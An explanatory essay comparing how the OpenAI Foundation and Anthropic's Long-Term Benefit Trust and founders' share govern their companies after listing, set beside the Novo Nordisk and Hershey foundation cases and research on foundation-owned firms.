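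The directors also have more potential allies outside the company. In 2023 no attorney general had an agreement with OpenAI about how the nonprofit should govern it. If managers tried to override the committee now, they would risk a dispute with California and Delaware that many reporters would cover. A registration statement would give reporters and officials more to check. The Foundation's directors could use that attention only if they were willing to make a disagreement public.

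Altman presents OpenAI's complicated structure as useful at the company's current scale. In an interview covered by Ma (2026) in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, he said OpenAI must sometimes make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". He also said that, with so much happening in AI safety, this was an "ill-advised moment" to list the company.

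The postponed offering only modestly supports that claim. Ma also notes that OpenAI was already leaning toward a delay in June, when markets were unsettled and SpaceX's shares had fallen sharply after an initial rise. A company with purely commercial aims might have waited too. A harder test of the Foundation's power would come if the committee wanted to stop an important model in the last weeks before the listing, with a price already under discussion and investors ready to buy.

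## Other bodies that hold a company to a purpose

Anthropic went public before OpenAI. Its offering in November 2026 raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Investors who bought shares have almost no say in choosing the board, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors and Anthropic's seven co-founders control the election of the rest. The trust is only a few years old, but foundations outside AI have controlled large companies for decades. The foundations that control the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the chocolate maker Hershey have both tried to use their power to make major changes.

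### How Anthropic's trust works

The trust has five seats and owns a single share of Class T stock. The share carries no claim on Anthropic's profits, but it lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The trust is meant to help Anthropic balance its duties as a public benefit corporation.

Anthropic's executives picked the first five trustees, according to an account quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), explains that trustees now serve one-year terms and elect their successors. The OpenAI Foundation's directors also choose their successors, so the quality of both bodies depends heavily on who joined first.

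Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names the four trustees in office when Anthropic filed, with one seat empty:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June
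- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security and joined in October

None of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees, is known mainly for that work, but he left in April 2024 and now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, another critical post, criticized the trust for being slow to replace him and a trustee who left the previous December. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. That seems fair, since Bernanke is presumably a good judge of whether a company has competent directors but would need expert help to judge whether a model is safe to release.

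The trustees have a right to advance notice of certain actions. According to loops, these include the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of Anthropic's shares. The trust also advises the board and the company's leaders, as Anthropic said when it announced an earlier trustee. But it has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Unlike OpenAI's committee, it therefore has no right to halt a release. If the trustees learned that Anthropic was about to launch a dangerous model, they could urge the directors to delay it. If the directors refused, the trustees could replace the ones they had elected, but the model might already be on sale by then.

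### The directors the trust has elected

The trust acquired its power in stages. At first it could elect one of Anthropic's five directors, and this number was to rise to three, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an explanation by the lawyers who designed the trust, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The trust was expected to reach three by November 2024, according to a press account from that year quoted in the LessWrong post.

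According to Anthropic, trust-appointed directors became a majority only in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the seven-seat board. The trust's other directors were Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Jay Kreps, a software executive; and apparently Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Anthropic's announcement of Liddell's appointment didn't say who elected him, but loops infers from the other seats that the trust did.

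The majority lasted about a month. Kreps resigned in May, and the trust had not filled his seat by October 7. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders: the chief executive, Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela, the company's president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had chosen. Under the certificate of incorporation then in force, the chief executive could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest. If the trust's three directors had voted to delay a model that summer and the other three to release it, Dario Amodei could have released it.

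In late October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the trust as choosing four of the seven directors. The trust had the right to choose four, but it left a seat empty for more than four months while it held a majority of only one, so it can't have expected a close vote. Perhaps the trustees were being careful about whom they chose, but they could have appointed someone temporarily.

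There is no public evidence that the trust has changed a decision at Anthropic, though it may have done so privately through its advice or the directors it elected. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, and Hastings is the lead independent director, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. They are well placed to object to a plan before managers announce it. But nobody from Anthropic has given testimony like Zico Kolter's about the two formal delays at OpenAI.

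### The founders' single share

When Anthropic went public, it created a second special share, called Class F, for a company owned by the seven co-founders. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose. Public investors have the other 49.9%. Anthropic warned in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any stockholder vote.

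With 50.1% of the stockholder vote, the founders decide almost everything that stockholders vote on, but they can't outvote the trust when it elects its directors, because only the Class T share counts there. On a full board, the trust chooses four directors and the founders effectively choose three, so the founders would need support from one of the trust's directors to win a board vote.

The founders will keep these votes even if they sell or give away nearly all their stock. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit, so it must have roughly 17 billion shares. Each founder therefore owns about 1.4% of Anthropic, and the seven together own about 10%. If they keep their promises to give away 80% of their stock, they will own about 2% and still cast 50.1% of the votes.

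Whether this helps the mission depends on the founders. People with little money left in the company have less reason to put profit first, which is the argument for keeping Anthropic's trustees from owning its stock. But at the $1.5 trillion valuation Reuters expected before the offering, a founder's original stake would be worth about $21 billion, and the fifth left after the gifts would still be worth more than $4 billion.

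The Class F share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at the company. Until then, a majority of the remaining founders decides how to vote the share, so each founder gains power as others leave. If only three were left, two of them, possibly Dario and Daniela Amodei, could control 50.1% of the votes. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share follows the votes of the ordinary Class A shares, so public investors would in effect decide.

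Reuters reported that when the founders' share lapses, the board will split into three groups of similar size, serving three-year terms. Public investors could then elect the directors the trust doesn't choose, but would need several annual meetings to replace them all. The trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz therefore expects the founders to run Anthropic for the foreseeable future, and the trust to run it once enough founders have left.

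The trust's power also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules. Anthropic has used the resulting exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors. OpenAI Group's agreement with California does not allow this.

### Can stockholders override the trust?

The main objection to the trust is that Anthropic's stockholders can apparently overrule, change or abolish it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* made this case in 2024, when Anthropic had not published the trust's terms. If the trustees elected directors who cost the stockholders a lot of money, the stockholders might remove the trustees' power. Trustees who knew this might avoid the conflict.

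In 2023, Anthropic's lawyers defended letting a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. They called this a "failsafe", because nobody had tried this kind of trust before and it might go wrong in ways its designers hadn't foreseen. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power, because mistakes would do more damage and the designers expected to have learned from experience by then. In its filing, the company similarly says it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

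This is a reasonable answer to a real problem. Fried and Reiter complain that nobody can remove the OpenAI Foundation's directors when they fail, and Anthropic's failsafe avoids that. But a failsafe is only as good as the people who can use it. In 2024 the critics were worried about investors, and Anthropic's largest investors included Amazon and Google. Its business partners now mostly hold Class N stock, which at Anthropic carries almost no votes. (OpenAI's Class N stock is the reverse, since the Foundation uses it to elect the board.)

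The threat to the trust now comes from inside the company. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, the founders and employees can overrule the trust together, but neither group can do it alone, so the founders would have to persuade the staff. Employees other than the founders receive Class E stock, which has no economic rights and votes only on a few matters.

That would probably be a serious obstacle if the founders wanted to abandon safety for profit, because many Anthropic employees joined out of concern about AI's dangers. It would be a much smaller one if the trust's directors dismissed a popular chief executive. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave for Microsoft to get Altman back in 2023, but Anthropic's employees could support their founders in a formal vote and keep their jobs.

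The terms were hard to check before the filing. In early October, loops found nothing in Anthropic's certificate that let other stockholders override the trust. Converting the trust's Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several classes. The override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which wasn't public. The certificate also referred to an unpublished voting agreement that seemed to include the trust, and loops couldn't rule out that this agreement limited which directors the trustees could elect.

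Critics worried less about another provision after looking into it. It lets Anthropic, and groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company for long enough, enforce the trust agreement. Presumably they can go to court if trustees break its rules, but not merely because they dislike a director the trustees chose.

### The trust and the Foundation compared

| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
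|---|---|---|
| Who elects its members | Its own directors | Its own trustees |
| Which company directors it elects | All of them | Four of seven |
| Who can remove those directors | The Foundation and, within strict limits, other stockholders | The trust |
| Who can take away its power | Nobody, unless the Foundation agrees or a court intervenes | The founders and employees together, according to Mowshowitz |
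| Money at stake | A stake worth about $275 billion, if it has fallen to 22% | None; trustees may not directly hold stock |
| Overlap with the company's board | Nine of its eleven members | No current trustee is a director |
| Power over a model's release | Its committee can halt one | None of its own |
| Outside enforcer | The attorneys general of California and Delaware | Anthropic and long-term stockholders, under the trust agreement |

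The Foundation has stronger legal rights in nearly every respect, but Anthropic's trustees are better placed to use theirs impartially. A trustee who wants to replace a director doesn't have to ask that director's fellow board members for their votes and doesn't lose money if Anthropic's shares fall, whereas a Foundation director at OpenAI may face both conflicts.

The trust lacks the Foundation's main advantage, supervision by public officials. It isn't a charity, so an attorney general doesn't have the same responsibility for it. Anthropic's directors owe no enforceable duty to the public either, since the company is a PBC. According to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), experts think the structure gives the company wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, said the real test will come "if and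 when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

That test may come soon for both companies. Kahn predicted in Fortune that the public offering would put increasing pressure on Anthropic's structure (*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, 2026). The founders' share protects the company from investors who want faster profits, even if the trust does nothing. So if Anthropic gives up a profitable product in the next few years, outsiders will have trouble telling whether the trust or the founders deserve the credit.

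### The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaces a board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation has used its votes more forcefully than either AI body has since 2023. Through a holding company, it owns about 28% of Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of Ozempic and Wegovy, but has about 77% of the votes. Its ownership stake is close to the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI Group after the recapitalization.

By the spring of 2025, Novo Nordisk's shares had lost more than half their value in a year, largely because the American company Eli Lilly was winning the market for weight-loss drugs. The Foundation then acted in several steps:

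1. In May, Novo Nordisk announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave. The Foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, started attending board meetings as an observer. He had been the company's chief executive for 16 years.
2. In August a new chief executive, Mike Doustdar, took over. He announced 9,000 job cuts the following month.
3. The Foundation asked for a broad change of the board. The company's chair, Helge Lund, wanted to add some new directors and keep most of the old ones.
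4. On October 21, after the two sides failed to agree, Lund and six other independent directors announced that they would step down.
5. On November 14, stockholders elected the Foundation's candidates at a special meeting, and Sørensen became chair of the company as well as of the Foundation.

Seven of the twelve directors left without a vote because they knew they would lose one. Four of the remaining five represented employees, and the other was the chief executive of the Foundation's holding company. Some investors and governance experts objected to Sørensen's two roles, but the Foundation had 77% of the votes and could ignore them.

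OpenAI's directors also had the votes they needed in November 2023, but they lost within five days. The Danish foundation was much better prepared. It had discussed the problem with the company for months, had a replacement who knew the business, and could point to a visible collapse in the share price. No rival offered to hire Novo Nordisk's entire staff, and the company would have kept its patents and factories even if some scientists had resigned.

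It is less clear whether the new board has improved the company. In February 2026 Novo Nordisk forecast that its sales would fall by 5% to 13% that year, and its shares dropped sharply. The new directors had been in office for less than three months, hardly long enough to be blamed for the decline or credited with a rescue. The case supports only the conclusion that a foundation with most of the votes can remove a board when it has planned carefully and investors also want better results.

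### The Hershey Trust tries to sell

In 2002 the state of Pennsylvania stopped a charity's trustees from giving up control of the Hershey chocolate company. Milton Hershey, the company's founder, had left his fortune to a boarding school for poor children. The Hershey Trust managed the school's money, including about 31% of the company's stock, which carried 77% of the votes.

Hershey stock made up more than half of the trust's assets, so a long decline in the chocolate business could have hurt the school. The attorney general's office had encouraged the trustees to diversify. In March 2002 they voted 15 to 2 to explore a sale of the company, and in July the plan became public. Hershey's share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30. Employees and residents of the town of Hershey, who feared that a buyer would close the factories, organized protests.

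Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked a local court to stop the sale, arguing that it would harm the community. On September 4 a judge barred the trustees from agreeing to any deal while the case continued. They had received an offer of about $12.5 billion from the chewing gum company Wrigley and a lower joint offer from Nestlé and Cadbury. On September 17 the trustees voted 10 to 7 to reject both and keep the company. Most of those trustees soon lost their seats in a reorganization of the board, and Pennsylvania passed a law that made such sales harder.

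*Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Sitkoff and Klick, 2008) estimates that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of Hershey stockholders' wealth, including roughly $850 million that belonged to the trust. The estimate comes from comparing Hershey's share price with the wider market. News of the sale had raised the price by more than 25%, and its cancellation lowered it by nearly 12%. On the paper's account, the attorney general protected the town at the expense of the children he was supposed to represent.

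The estimate counts only stockholders' losses and leaves out the jobs a buyer might have cut in the town, which Milton Hershey had cared about as well as the school. But Sitkoff and Klick are right that the school was the trust's main beneficiary. Hardly any of its pupils could vote, so an attorney general, who answers to voters, had less electoral reason to protect their interests.

California's attorney general could face a similar temptation. Suppose the Foundation decided to sell OpenAI Group to a more careful developer in another country. The sale might serve humanity but eliminate thousands of jobs in California. The 21 days' notice would give the attorney general time to oppose the sale, and he would have strong political reasons to do so.

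OpenAI has one advantage over Hershey, because the OpenAI Foundation can diversify and keep control, whereas Hershey's trustees could expect a much better price for their stock if they sold control as well.

### How well do foundation-owned companies perform?

Foundations own or control several other large companies in northern Europe, including the brewer Carlsberg and the German engineering company Bosch. Economists had reason to expect such companies to do badly, because the foundation's directors don't get richer when profits rise and no outside investor can buy the company and replace them.

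*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) compared companies listed on the Copenhagen stock exchange and found that the foundation-owned ones did at least as well as the others. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen and colleagues, 2018) found that Danish foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often and borrowed less than other companies. Danish research estimates that a foundation-owned company has about a 60% chance of surviving for 40 years, compared with about 10% for other companies.

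The survival figures probably exaggerate the benefit of foundation ownership. Founders usually give a foundation a company that is already successful. A company also disappears from the statistics when another business buys it, which seldom happens if a foundation owns it and refuses to sell. Results from German companies are more mixed.

In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, Hansmann and Thomsen (2013) studied how a foundation's separation from the company it owns relates to the company's financial performance, a question that bears directly on OpenAI. They examined 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008, and their measure of separation included how far the two boards overlapped. Companies that were more separate from their foundations performed better. Their explanation is that directors at some distance see the company much as an outside investor would, and judge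 its managers by results.

This is some evidence against having nine dual directors, but a correlation in 113 companies doesn't prove that separation caused the better results. Well-run foundations might have chosen both separate boards and good managers. The study also measured profit, not safety. Separation apparently made the foundations more demanding owners on financial matters, and it might make the OpenAI Foundation more demanding about safety too, but only if its directors know how to recognize good results. That is harder than reading a profit figure in an annual report, because a model's danger may become visible only after its release.

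### Why AI companies may be different

In most foundation-owned companies, the company's profit supports the foundation's purpose. The Novo Nordisk Foundation exists partly to provide a stable base for the company's business, and uses its dividends for research. Hershey's profits pay for a school. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust may have to decide whether their company's main product is too dangerous to sell, which neither of those foundations had to do. Research on ordinary profitability can't predict whether they will give up money when they face that decision.

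Most of the research comes from Denmark, where foundations have owned companies for generations and a government agency supervises the foundations. American examples are rare. Since 1969, US tax law has generally stopped a private foundation and its insiders from together holding more than 20% of a company's voting stock. This limit doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation because it is legally a public charity.

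A foundation is also in a much stronger position if its company doesn't need outside money. Novo Nordisk paid for most of its growth from its own profits, so its foundation could replace the board without worrying that investors would refuse to fund the next factory. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed but had promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, by Mowshowitz's count. Its trustees have no stock to lose, but they still must consider whether lenders and investors would keep paying for that computing power after a fight over the board.
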